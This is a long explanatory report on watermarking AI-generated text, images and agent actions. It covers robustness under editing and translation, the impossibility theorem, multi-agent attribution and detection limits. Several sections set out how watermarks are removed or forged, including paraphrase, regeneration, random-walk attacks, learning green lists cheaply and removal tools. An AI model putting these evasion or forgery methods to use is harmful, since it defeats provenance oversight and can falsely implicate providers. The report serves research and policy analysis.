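Before an investigator can ask a court for a company's logs, a detector has to find that company's watermark, and by then someone may have rewritten the text. The 200-token passage from the worked example gives an idea of how much a rewrite costs. It had 130 green tokens, or 65%, and scored z = 4.24. Suppose that an editor replaces half of its tokens. Of the 100 that remain, about 65 are green. The editor doesn't know the key, so about 50 of the 100 new tokens are green by chance. The passage now has 115 green tokens, or 57.5%:

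z = (115 − 100) / 7.07 = 2.12

The detector now needs 800 tokens to reach a z-score of 4.24, as it did for the factual text with the same share of green tokens. If only a quarter of the signal survives, it needs 3,200 tokens, because z grows only with the square root of the text's length.

### Why scattered edits do the most damage

This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every token the editor keeps also keeps its mark. In the basic green-list scheme, the preceding token determines which tokens are green. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) explains that the software hashes the preceding tokens, so even a slight change to them produces an unrelated result. A token therefore counts as evidence only if the token before it also survives. If the editor's changes fall at random, both survive in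 only one place in four, and z drops to 1.06. SynthID-Text depends on the last four tokens. In a green-list scheme with the same dependence, five tokens in a row would have to survive, which happens in about one place in 32, and z would be 0.13.

People rarely edit at random, though. If the editor rewrites only the second half of the passage, nearly all the remaining tokens still have their old neighbours, and z stays near 2.12. A detector that tested only the first half would get a z of 3.0, but it would have to try many stretches of text to find that half, and each try is another chance of a false alarm.

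In the food-recall example, the freelance editor rewrote a third of model B's text. If the text originally had a watermark score of 4.24, it would still score about 2.83 if the changes were in one continuous block. Scattered changes would reduce the score to 1.89 under the basic scheme, and to 0.56 if each list depended on four tokens.

A provider can limit the damage by making the mark independent of neighbouring words. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) bases the mark on a secret sequence of random numbers, and the detector lines the text up with that sequence. With the models OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, the detector found the mark in passages of 35 tokens after random edits to 40–50% of the tokens, at a false positive rate of 1%. It did much worse with Alpaca-7B, which answers instructions as a chatbot does. Only about a quarter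 of Alpaca-7B's responses, which had a median length of around 100 tokens, were detectable, because they left less choice of words.

Detection of OpenAI's text watermark falls to 17% once 25% of the words have changed, according to the headline figure in Rijo's article about the watermark.

### Paraphrase and translation

Two tests from 2026 measured how well watermarks survive rewriting by another model. Schäfer and colleagues generated 200-token passages with Llama-3.2-3B, then had GPT-4o-mini, a more capable model, paraphrase them or translate them into German or French. In *SemField*, Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026) used three small models to continue 500 news-style documents. One of their paraphrasing programs reworded each sentence separately, while a larger language model rewrote whole documents and kept as little of the wording as it could.

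The table shows the percentage of marked texts that each detector found when set to flag 1% of unmarked texts. The figures from Gumma and colleagues are for the model Qwen3-1.7B.

| Change | Test | Green list | SynthID-Text | Best scheme tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Schäfer and colleagues | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Paraphrase | Schäfer and colleagues | 19.9 | 42.3 | 64.6 |
| German translation | Schäfer and colleagues | 2.7 | 2.3 | 52.1 |
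| French translation | Schäfer and colleagues | 1.9 | 2.5 | 29.9 |
| Sentence-by-sentence paraphrase | Gumma and colleagues | 80.4 | 59.2 | 94.6 |
| Complete rewrite | Gumma and colleagues | 10.6 | 11.2 | 76.0 |

SynthID-Text matters most here because Google uses it and Anthropic uses a version of it. After translation, its detector flagged barely more than 1% of watermarked texts, and it was set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake. Even that small difference may not be real, because Schäfer and colleagues set the threshold on English text and the false positive rate could be different in German or French. Model A's watermark would therefore almost certainly be gone once model B had translated the recall report, although model B might add its own. Under the EU Code, marks should withstand paraphrase and repeated translation as far as is technically feasible.

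The two tests differ on paraphrase partly because they set different tasks. In one, GPT-4o-mini only had to preserve meaning and tone, as it might for a user who wants smoother prose, and SynthID-Text still worked on 42% of the passages. The other used a complete rewrite, which is closer to what someone hiding the text's origin would want. The detector then found 11% of the texts from Qwen3-1.7B, and 5% and 8% of those from the other two models. The tests also give different results on whether SynthID-Text or the green list survives paraphrase better, so a regulator needs to know more than a scheme's name, including its settings, to judge how robust it is.

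The strongest results come from semantic watermarks, which tie the mark to meaning instead of exact wording. In SemField, a scheme by Gumma and colleagues, the model drafts 64 candidates for each sentence. The software turns each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the one that brings the document's total closest to a secret direction. Paraphrasing preserves much of the signal because a paraphrase has a similar meaning and therefore a similar embedding.

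Schäfer and colleagues apply the same idea to single words, giving words with similar meanings similar bonuses, even across languages. Zhiwei He and colleagues had proposed a similar method, X-SIR, in 2024 after finding that translation could make detection no better than guessing. In the later test, X-SIR detected the watermark in 29% of the German translations and 21% of the French ones.

Semantic marks take more computation to produce, and far more when a scheme drafts 64 versions of every sentence. The scheme by Schäfer and colleagues needs less, but the setting that detected 52% of German translations also reduced quality. When GPT-4o-mini compared marked and unmarked passages, it preferred the unmarked ones more often, by a margin of 10.8% of all comparisons. For SynthID-Text the margin was 0.2%. Both teams worked with small models. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI still mark individual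 word choices.

### Summaries, mixed documents and human rewriting

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* reported in 2023 that paraphrasing weakened a green-list mark but usually left it detectable if the text was long enough. It measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

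GPT-3.5 often summarized when paraphrasing, sometimes cutting the length by more than half. The detection AUC was still above 0.9 for 600-token texts that shrank to about 300 tokens. This is the closest thing to a test of summaries, though a one-paragraph summary of a long report would keep far fewer of the original phrases.

A watermark detector can have a high AUC but still miss many marked texts when few false positives are allowed. In one of Gumma and colleagues' tests, the green-list scheme had an AUC of 0.91 after paraphrasing but detected only 45% of the marked texts at a 1% false positive rate. Someone accusing a person of using AI needs a low false positive rate, so the 45% figure is more relevant than the AUC.

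Volunteers in the 2023 study also rewrote marked text to try to remove the watermark. They weakened it considerably, but the detector could usually still find it given about 800 tokens of text, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. Detection may therefore work for long articles, but product reviews and social media posts are usually too short.

Human text around a marked passage dilutes the signal without destroying it. When the researchers inserted 150 marked tokens into a human-written passage, for a total of 600, the AUC stayed above 0.95. Gumma and colleagues added unrelated sentences until these made up 80% of each document. Their basic scheme then detected 37–53% of the documents, depending on the model.

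A rival scheme, SimMark, seemed to improve under the same treatment, reaching almost 100%, but the extra sentences may explain the rise. Its detector scores pairs of neighbouring sentences, so the additions created more pairs, which can raise the total. Padding should not make a text look more artificial, so such a rise is a warning about the detector.

### Images

Image watermarks generally withstand ordinary handling much better than text watermarks. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes a mark designed to remain detectable after someone crops, compresses, filters or screenshots a picture. That is a design goal, not a measured rate, but Nemecek and colleagues correctly read Meta's Pixel Seal watermark after compression, cropping and simulated screenshots.

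Regeneration, in which a generative model redraws a picture so that it looks nearly the same, is a much greater threat to watermarks than conventional distortions are. Xuandong Zhao and colleagues reported in 2023 that it removed 93–99% of the watermarks made by the RivaGAN scheme, while the conventional distortions they tried removed no more than 3%. At the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024, teams competed to erase invisible watermarks without visibly damaging the pictures, and the winners removed 95.7% of the watermarks.

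These results are old, and neither comes from a test of SynthID's current image watermark. They suggest that the mark in the recall photograph would probably survive the news site's resizing and perhaps the reader's screenshot. It might not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it, or an edit by somebody who only wants an image model to "improve" the picture.

### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, no watermarking scheme can stop determined evaders. The paper calls a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without making the output significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes. The theorem rules out strong watermarks, even if the key is secret and the attacker doesn't know which scheme the provider uses.

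The proof makes two assumptions about the attacker:

- **Judging quality:** the attacker can find out how good any answer y is as a response to a prompt x. A function Q(x, y) expresses this as a grade between 0 and 1.
- **Making small random changes:** each change has a reasonable chance of preserving the grade, and a series of such changes can lead from one good answer to any other fairly quickly.

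The argument starts from the fact that a useful detector rarely flags unmarked text, so marked texts must be a small share of all the good answers to a prompt. An attacker can repeatedly make small random changes to a marked text, keeping each change only if the result is still a good answer. After enough changes, the result no longer depends on the original text. It is then probably unmarked, because most good answers are, and its grade is at least as high as the original's.

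An attacker trying to remove a watermark has more freedom than a paraphraser, because the new answer can differ in meaning from the original. For example, a student who wants to hide the origin of an essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade.

Zhang and colleagues think that both assumptions usually hold. Judging an answer is generally easier than writing one, so the watermarked model could judge its own answers, and a much weaker model can make the small changes. A prompt with only one good answer is an exception, but such an answer cannot carry a watermark anyway. They expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve.

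In tests on news text from Llama 2, the attack lowered the average z-score of the green-list scheme from 6.2 to 1.6 and also removed the marks of two other schemes. GPT-4's comparisons favored the original texts only slightly, but they covered only texts from which the attack had removed the mark.

*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) challenges both assumptions. The time the random walk takes is proportional to 1/(1 − g), where g is the second-largest eigenvalue of the matrix that describes its steps. A g very close to 1 would therefore make the attack impractical. Nobody can compute g for a set of texts this large, so Harel-Canada and colleagues checked whether language models could tell which of two starting texts an altered version came from. The models succeeded in all 4,555 tests, even after as many as 1,000 small changes, which suggests that the walk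 is slow.

The study also compared automated judges of quality with human ratings of 795 edits. The best judge had an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, of only 77%. On average, the attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but this fell to only about 10% when counting just the cases where people agreed that the quality had survived.

The finding about slow walks is weaker evidence for watermarks than it looks, because a text can keep its subject and structure, which may be enough to recognise its source, and still lose the pattern of word choices that a detector measures. GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases kept the meaning of Schäfer and colleagues' passages, but SynthID-Text missed more than half of the paraphrases. The attacks' low success rates are better evidence, but they average methods that range from changing single words to rewriting whole documents. The tests also didn't include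 SynthID-Text, and the best judge they used was a version of GPT-4o, so a newer model might guide an attack better.

The theorem also concerns attackers who have only weaker models of their own. Anyone with an equally good model that adds no watermark can ask that model for a new answer. Schäfer and colleagues note that people who run a model on their own computers can typically turn off its watermark.

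### Forgery and false attribution

Removing a watermark protects the person who used AI, whereas forging one falsely implicates a provider that had nothing to do with the text. For example, if someone put Anthropic's watermark on a defamatory article, the detector would wrongly attribute the article to Claude.

A forger doesn't need the key if the watermark's pattern is simple enough to learn. The 2023 reliability study warned that an outsider who saw enough output could work out the green lists when each list depends on only one preceding token. Nikola Jovanović, Robin Staab and Martin Vechev carried out such an attack in 2024. For less than $50, they could forge or remove the marks of several schemes that researchers had considered safe, succeeding more than 80% of the time on average.

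Providers can make a watermark's pattern harder to learn by having each token choice depend on more preceding tokens, but then each edit destroys more of the watermark. Using a single green list for the whole text helps the watermark survive editing, but the list is easy to reverse-engineer, which makes forgery easier.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) explains that the usual guarantee against false positives applies only to text written independently of the watermark key. It does not cover forgery, because a forger has studied marked outputs and the forged text therefore isn't independent of the key. The paper defines a stronger property, unforgeability, which means that even someone who has seen many marked outputs cannot, with realistic computing power, produce a text that the detector accepts but that is very different from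 all of those outputs.

Earlier unforgeable schemes hid a digital signature of one block of text in the next block. Changing even one bit of the signed block made the signature invalid, which stopped forgers from attaching it to new text but also meant that any edit to the block destroyed the watermark. Lin and colleagues instead sign a kind of hash that lets a verifier check whether a block is close to the original without having the original. Their scheme therefore tolerates some changes but still rejects text that is far from anything the model wrote.

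The scheme tolerates only substitutions. Adding or deleting one word can shift everything after it, and paraphrasing or translating the text defeats the scheme. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of closeness excludes many ways of removing a watermark. A version that anyone can check without a secret key tolerates a smaller share of changes. The work consists of definitions and proofs, not a tested product.

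The verifier can also recover most of the original wording, which would be valuable in disputes. If the freelance editor had only swapped one company's name for another of the same length, the verifier could show which name model B had written. But the editor rewrote a third of the text, which would almost certainly have broken the mark.

Existing watermarks cannot show whether an error came from the model or from an editor. Replacing one green token in the 200-token passage can change whether that token and the next one count as green, which at worst lowers z from 4.24 to 3.96. The text still looks like the model's work, even though the editor introduced the false statement. Any watermark that survives small edits has this weakness, because a small edit can change what a sentence claims.

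In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), Fairoze and colleagues prove that an image watermark can be robust, checkable by anyone and impossible to forge if three components exist: a digital signature, a watermark with room to carry it, and a reliable way to compress images so that only similar ones get similar codes. Lin and colleagues report that the candidates for the third component failed because it was easy to find pictures that looked different but had similar codes.

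False attribution can also happen without a forger. In October, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI. The people who posted them said the labels were wrong, and Google updated the detector after the investigation. A photographer whose work is mislabelled has to disprove the detector's result without seeing the evidence behind it.

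### Which users a watermark can catch

Watermarks work best against people who copy a long answer and leave it unchanged. Even a check that is easy to evade can catch many of them. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (Huang, Raffel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the machine learning conference ICML hid instructions in submitted papers to identify reviewers who broke its rules on language models. The instructions weren't watermarks, and anyone who knew about them could easily avoid them, but they exposed hundreds of violations.

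Some people who try to evade detection will fail without realizing it. Within days of Anthropic's announcement that it would watermark Claude's output, developers were offering removal tools, including one with more than 4,500 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that such tools often strip only metadata or hidden characters. That leaves a watermark in the choice of words intact.

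Someone who corrects a few sentences of a watermarked 1,000-word article will probably leave the watermark detectable, while someone who translates a short watermarked answer for a colleague will probably erase it without meaning to. An enforcement system that relied on watermarks would therefore treat people differently based on how they happened to edit, rather than on what they had tried to hide.

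Watermark detection would also lead to some false accusations, especially where watermarked text is rare. Phan and colleagues consider a million documents, of which 0.1% are watermarked. A detector that finds 90% of the watermarked documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 correctly and 999 by mistake. If rewriting reduced the detection rate to 42%, only about 30% of the flagged documents would be watermarked.

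The same detector can be useful if nobody has to judge individual documents. Susser and colleagues compare this to testing wastewater for disease, which measures how far an infection has spread without diagnosing anyone. Suppose a platform's detector flags 5% of new articles and has a false positive rate of 1%. If nobody edited the articles, about 4% of new articles began as marked text. If everyone paraphrased them as in Schäfer and colleagues' test, SynthID-Text would find only 42% of the marked ones, and the share would be about 10%. The platform can estimate this range without accusing any author.

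Most determined evaders will escape detection by using a model without a watermark, rewriting thoroughly or translating. Huang and colleagues point out that a public detector would also help evaders, who could keep editing until it no longer detected the mark. They propose detection keys that work only for certain subjects, so that a conference organiser, for instance, could test only papers in one field. The EU Code also reduces this risk by allowing text detectors to be restricted to verified experts.

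## What happens when outputs pass between models and agents

Nobody in the food-recall example is trying to evade detection. Suppose model A's report named the wrong company and both models watermark their text. Translation would almost certainly remove model A's watermark, and model B's would replace it, because model B generates every word of the translated version.

A detector would therefore find model B's mark, although model B only passed on the mistake. A watermark identifies the last model that chose most of the words, not the source of the content. Anthropic warns that text with Claude's mark may not have originated with Claude. Model B's provider would need a copy of the model's input to show that the error was already in the report, and the watermark doesn't contain that input.

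### Text with two watermarks

A model that only polishes a text leaves many of the earlier words in place, so parts of both models' marks may be present. Suppose a second model replaces half of the tokens in the 200-token passage from the earlier worked example and adds an equally strong mark. Each mark then covers only half of the passage. The first mark's z-score drops from 4.24 to at most 2.12, as it did when an editor replaced half of the tokens, and the second mark's z-score is also at most 2.12. At a threshold of 4, neither company's detector would flag the passage, even though AI wrote all of it.

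In *Lost in Overlap*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested such collisions. They had LLaMA-2-13B write passages with a weak green-list watermark (a bonus of δ = 2) and then paraphrase them, with or without a second watermark. The table shows how often each detector detected its watermark when set to flag 1% of unwatermarked texts.

| Second step | First mark found (%) | Second mark found (%) |
|---|---|---|
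| None | 99.9 | – |
| Paraphrase without a watermark | 71.7 | – |
| Paraphrase with a weak green list (δ = 2) | 52.8 | 19.8 |
| Paraphrase with a strong green list (δ = 5) | 4.1 | 97.4 |
| Paraphrase with a weak semantic watermark | 3.4 | 90.1 |

A strong second mark nearly erased the first. When both were weak green-list marks, the first survived more often than the second, probably because the paraphraser kept many of the original phrases. The two detection rates in that row add up to 73%, so at least 27% of the passages had no detectable mark. Further rounds of marked paraphrasing made every mark harder to find.

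Luo and colleagues suggest that someone without any key could exploit this competition by trying to add a weak mark to a text and treating failure as a sign that it already has one. Adding a weak green list worked in 99.9% of unmarked texts but in no more than 25% of texts with a semantic mark. However, the 99.9% appears to come from free writing and the 25% from paraphrasing, which leaves less choice of words, so the comparison exaggerates the effect.

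The experiment tested only schemes that add a bonus to favoured words and did not include SynthID-Text. Its specific detection rates may therefore not apply to the marks Google and Anthropic use, although those marks also depend on exact words.

Marks interfere with each other much less in pictures than in text. *Made to Measure* (2026) put three watermarks into each of 100 images, and a detector could still read all three with little loss, though the order in which they were added mattered. *Signpost Watermarking* (2026) found that most pairs of image marks coexist well without special training. In video, adding a second mark lowered the accuracy of the first by no more than 0.025. Watermarking tools make small changes to an existing picture, whereas a language model replaces the words that held the earlier mark. The recall photograph could therefore carry one mark from its generator and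 another from an editing tool, unless that tool redrew the whole picture.

### A separate key for each agent

Several agents often write different parts of one document. Their logs may show which agent wrote which part, but somebody who pastes the text into an email doesn't usually include the logs. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose Implicit Execution Tracing, a method that recovers this information from the text alone.

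1. Each agent has its own key. Before the agent writes a token, the software uses the key and the preceding token to shuffle the vocabulary. It slightly raises some tokens' scores and lowers others, following a pattern that belongs to that agent, and then reverses the shuffle.
2. An auditor holds a registry of every agent's key and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For each token j in the finished text, the auditor can look up x_j(a), which measures how strongly agent a's pattern favours that token.
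3. The auditor averages these values over a sliding window of w tokens, normally 64, and then moves the window forward by 16 tokens. Agent a's score for the window that starts at token t is f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x_t(a) + … + x_(t+w−1)(a)].
4. For each window, the auditor subtracts the second-highest agent's score from the highest. The margin is wide inside one agent's passage and narrow around a hand-over. If one agent wrote tokens 1 to 200 and another wrote the next 200, a window starting at token 169 contains 32 tokens from each, and the margin is close to zero.
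5. A single narrow margin could be chance, so the auditor keeps a running total of how far the margins differ from their average. A boundary goes where that total is furthest from zero, provided it passes a set threshold. The auditor then assigns each stretch between boundaries to the agent with the highest score there.

Nian and colleagues tested this on agents running Llama-3.1-8B in three arrangements. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a central agent exchanges messages with all the others, and in a tree, agents delegate to agents below them. With four agents, the method attributed 86.3% of tokens correctly in the chain, 86.6% in the star and 86.7% in the tree. With six agents, the figures were 82.9%, 83.0% and 81.8%.

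GPT-5-mini, which divided the text without any keys, got at most 32% right. Ordinary green lists with a separate key for each agent reached 79–83%, so most of the benefit comes from having separate keys. The new method was much better at recovering the order of the agents' passages. That order may not show which agent instructed which, because a coordinating agent may write very little of the final text.

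A second test used records of failed tasks, each labeled with the agent responsible and the step where the decisive error occurred. A small language model read the records and tried to identify both, using three procedures. With the agents' names intact, it identified the responsible agent in 35–54% of cases. Without the names, it succeeded in 0–4%. When the tracing method had restored the names, the rate rose to 21–25%, but the model found the decisive step in no more than 15% of cases. A stronger model might do better, but identifying whose mistake ruined a result is still clearly harder than identifying who wrote a passage.

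The method assumes that every agent marks its text honestly and that the auditor has all the keys. It doesn't cover agents whose operators turn the mark off, agents that imitate another's mark, or models whose providers don't let customers change how the software picks words. In the food-recall example, two competing companies would have to give their keys to the same auditor. The freelance editor has no key, but the method as described assigns every stretch of text to a registered agent, so it would credit the editor's sentences to whichever agent scored highest.

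Adding unused keys to the registry barely reduced accuracy, which fell from 86.3% to 86.0% with four active agents when the registry grew from four keys to twelve. The auditor picks the agent that fits best rather than testing whether the text carries a mark at all, so extra keys matter much less than they would in a search through a million users' keys. But Phan and colleagues point out that operators change their keys and models over time. An auditor would have to keep old keys and tokenizers for as long as anyone might want to check an old document.

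Tracing also fails if a later model replaces the words. Translating text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by only about 5%, but the auditor in that test knew the true boundaries, and the round trip restored much of the original wording. There is no evidence that model A's pattern would survive in model B's translation, so the method would probably attribute the whole translation to model B. The error in the recall report is a company name of a few tokens, much shorter than the 64-token window, so the method could only identify the agent that wrote the surrounding passage.

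### Marking an agent's actions

An agent also makes choices that leave no wording behind, such as which website to search for details of the recall. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) hides an identifier in those choices. At each step, the agent lists its possible actions with a probability for each. The software then uses a secret key to pick one, which encodes part of the identifier without changing the odds.

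Suppose the agent assigns a 60% probability to searching the food regulator's website and 40% to searching the manufacturer's. The software picks the regulator's site 20% of the time, which is the difference between the two probabilities, and encodes nothing. The other 80% of the time, it picks between the two sites at even odds, and that choice encodes one bit. Overall, it still picks the regulator's site 20% + 40% = 60% of the time. A checker who has the key, the probabilities and a record of the actions can reverse the process and read the bits.

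*Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier scheme, Agent Guide, which makes certain actions more frequent and then tests whether they occur too often. In a simulated household, agents completed 89.5% of tasks without a mark, 78.8% with a mark of that earlier kind and 89.3% with AgentMark. However, AgentMark has limited capacity. When agents chose among software tools, a task carried about 4.9 bits on average. A 20-bit identifier, enough to distinguish a million agents, would need about six tasks with eight spare bits to keep false positives below 1%.

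The operator has to log each decision, its context and the probabilities. Huang and colleagues found that the identifier can survive some missing log entries, but when they reworded descriptions of what the agent had observed, only 16.8% of the marked steps still gave the same bits. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, note that this test kept the key for each step fixed, so the drop reflects changes in the agent's own probabilities. In real use, rewording could also change the keys, because AgentMark derives them from the context.

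Renaming a tool can also break a mark, because earlier schemes depend on the tool's exact name. Ji and colleagues instead group tools with similar meanings and mark the choice of group. Each of their tests pooled 20 tasks. After another model reworded the tools' names and descriptions, their detector found the mark 49–66% of the time, compared with 5–17% for a scheme that used exact names. Without rewording, the exact-name scheme found every mark and theirs found only 71–84%.

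They also studied forgery, which they say earlier work on agents had not examined. With the strongest setting, forgers who chose new actions passed the check about 1% of the time. Forgers who combined steps copied from a marked agent passed 76–98% of the time. A log that carries a vendor's mark is therefore weak evidence that the vendor's agent took the actions it records.

### Logs, signatures and agent identifiers

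The news site could more easily find where the wrong name came from if it kept copies of model A's report and model B's translation. Comparing them would show whether the name was already wrong in the report. The site runs the agent, so it can do this without the model companies' help. The table compares keeping copies with other options.

| Method | What it could show | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
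| A text mark for each agent | Which agent worded each passage | Every agent marks its text, and an auditor holds all the keys |
| Marks on actions | Which agent made a series of choices | The operator logs choices and probabilities, and the checker has the key |
| Logs | What each model received and returned | Every operator keeps its records and is willing to disclose them |
| Signed messages | Who sent a text and whether it changed later | Every sender has a signing key, and recipients keep the messages |
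| Agent identifiers | Which agent made a request, and for whom | Agents identify themselves truthfully, and recipients record it |

Logs contain the most information but are also the most sensitive, because they include whatever customers typed. Someone outside the organisation may receive only an edited version or nothing. Nian and colleagues give this as a reason for putting the evidence in the text.

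Signed messages help when the parties don't trust each other's logs. If model A's provider signed the report, it could not later deny sending that wording. If model B's provider then signed its translation together with a hash of the report, anyone holding both messages could confirm that one came from the other. Any participant that doesn't sign leaves a gap in the chain. The signatures would not show that the report was true, which is also a limit of signed metadata on a photograph.

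*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should state in each web request who it is, whom it represents and what it wants. Browsers already identify themselves to websites in a similar way. The paper also proposes signed records of how a text was derived and how closely a person supervised it. The design is for a future web and is not a standard in force. A dishonest agent could give a false name unless websites also required a signature they could check.

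The EU's marking duty does not require these records, and it does not apply to agent-to-agent messages that no person perceives. The news site still has good reason to keep the records, because it may need them to recover its losses from a supplier.

### Outputs that come back as sources

The published article can become an input to other systems. Many AI products search for relevant documents and give them to the model along with the user's question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Next month, an agent asked about food recalls might retrieve the article and repeat the wrong name. Its answer would carry the mark of whichever model worded it, with no sign of model A or model B.

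The news site's visible label could also disappear, because the person asking might never open the article and would then see the label only if the agent passed it on. Bandara and colleagues cite an estimate by the marketing software firm Semrush that 93% of searches in AI modes end without a click. A careful user who asks three different assistants might also mistake three repetitions of one article for independent confirmation. Bandara and colleagues call the wider problem "epistemic recursion", in which agents write from other agents' text, with less and less connection to anything a person checked.

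Companies may also use the article to train a new model. Watermarks leave a trace in that model even when the original wording is lost. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this effect radioactivity. A model trained on text with too many green tokens learns to favour those tokens. To test a suspect model, an investigator with the key gives it a text and records its most likely next token at each point. If the model never trained on marked text, its predictions should be green about as often as expected by chance.

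The test can be very sensitive. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports results for models fine-tuned (trained further) on data that was 10% watermarked. When the investigator had full access to the model, the test gave a result that would occur by chance less than once in ten billion tests. The test also worked at 10% when the investigator could only send questions and read answers. According to *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025), the strength of the trace also depends on the model's size and the fine-tuning method.

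A company that trains a model on a competitor's outputs may not notice that they are watermarked. *TextSeal* (2026) trained small models on a larger model's solutions to mathematics problems, and they improved about as much whether or not the solutions were watermarked. A detectable pattern can pass between models even without text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the first model only gave numerical scores to the second model's answers, and the second still picked up the pattern. The pattern remained detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

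Such a trace is evidence about a whole training set. It can help an AI company show that a competitor trained on its outputs, but it can't show that the recall article caused a later model to name the wrong firm. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* cautions that the trace may not reveal when someone has used the new model, so the new model's provider still has to watermark that model's outputs.

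### Rules that judge one output at a time

Outputs that are each acceptable can combine into a harmful result. A rule that applies to each output separately would not prohibit any of them. Marking outputs as AI-generated would help little, because the marks can show that AI made the parts but not that the parts belong together.

A provider can look for suspicious patterns in the requests from one account, but it sees only the work that passes through its own service. To see the rest, providers would have to pool records of their customers' requests. This would come close to the universal surveillance that Mowshowitz fears, and most of the people whose requests matched a suspicious pattern would probably have innocent reasons.

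Origin-neutral law is better suited to this problem because a court can judge the finished result. In a fraud case, it can consider a whole series of messages and hold the person who combined them responsible, even if no single message was unlawful. But the court usually acts after the damage is done, and it needs a person to hold responsible. If an agent combined the parts and nobody asked for the result, the court first has to decide whose act it was.

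To prevent such results, a regulator would have to look at the whole process. It could require the operator of a group of agents to test what they produce together before deploying them. This rule would apply to a system, and would bring back much of the advance testing that supporters of output rules hoped to avoid.

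## Human editing, approval and liability for published output

A court can more easily attribute a text to someone who signed it or published it under their own name. People who handle AI text also change its wording, which makes it harder to tell who wrote what. In the food-recall example, the freelance editor rewrote a third of the article and the news site put its name on the result.

### Why a mark cannot separate writing from editing

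A text watermark shows that a model chose many of the words, but not what the user gave the model. The model generates every word of its reply whether someone asks for an article in one line or pastes in their own article and asks for a smoother version. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two thirds of writing requests were to change the user's own text.

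When a person and a model write separate paragraphs, each word has a clear author. Thai and colleagues argue that nobody can assign individual words to either of them when the model paraphrases the person's paragraph, because the ideas are the person's and the wording is the model's. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) describes a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, while editors choose, rewrite and check the material. A watermark that survived in the article would not show which of these jobs the AI had done.

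A detector cannot always estimate how much of a document is watermarked. Suppose that 57.5% of the tokens are green under a green-list scheme, when chance would give 50%. Half of the document could be marked text with 65% green tokens, a quarter could be marked text with 80%, or a model could have written all of it on a subject that left little choice of words. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* that green counts alone cannot determine the watermarked proportion if the checker doesn't know the model's word probabilities.

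They show that a checker can estimate the share under schemes such as Aaronson's, which give each token a number between 0 and 1 instead of a colour. Where the model had a real choice of words, marked text contains very few tokens with numbers near 0, so the frequency of such tokens indicates how much of the document is unmarked. But the estimate measures only how much of the watermark survives. It could still be close to 100% if model B had translated a report that a person wrote.

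### Measuring the degree of AI editing

Several teams have tried to measure AI editing from the style of the finished text, without a watermark. Thai and colleagues collected 303 editing instructions, from correcting mistakes to substantial rewriting, and had models apply them to human-written texts. They trained a detector, EditLens, to predict how much each edited text differed from its original, without seeing the original. EditLens sorted texts into human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated with about 90% accuracy. Some of the team work for Pangram Labs, which sells AI detection.

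Different kinds of AI editing can produce the same overall score, so *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) estimates both Q, the share of words that AI editing affected, and M, the average size of those edits on a scale from 0 to 1. The overall amount of editing is S = Q × M. S is 0.2 both for light polishing that affects 80% of the words with an average size of 0.25 and for heavy rewriting that affects 25% of the words with an average size of 0.8.

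MixDetect was good at locating edited words, with an AUC of 0.885, but worse at judging how much each one had changed. For replaced words, the correlation between the predicted and actual size of the change was only 0.38. MixDetect also cannot highlight a deletion, because a deleted word has no position in the finished text. If model B introduced the error by cutting the manufacturer's name and keeping a supplier's, MixDetect could not highlight the most important edit.

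*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) helps explain why AI-edited text is hard to recognise. It compares 14 measures of style across about 45,000 human-written and AI-generated texts and 273,420 AI-edited ones. Generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning its word use was more evenly spread. AI editing made vocabulary only slightly more varied and lowered entropy. Because editing and generation changed entropy in opposite directions, a detector trained on fully generated text may miss edited text.

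Other researchers use categories instead of a score. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, distinguish human writing, surface polishing by AI, restructuring by AI and full generation. They argue that the degree of AI involvement is a fact about the writing process and that a detector's score does not directly reveal it. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) separates a text's creator from its editor, so it classifies AI text disguised as human writing separately from human text polished by AI. The study advises checking its detector's predictions manually before acting on them, and notes that a real text may have gone through a longer series of edits.

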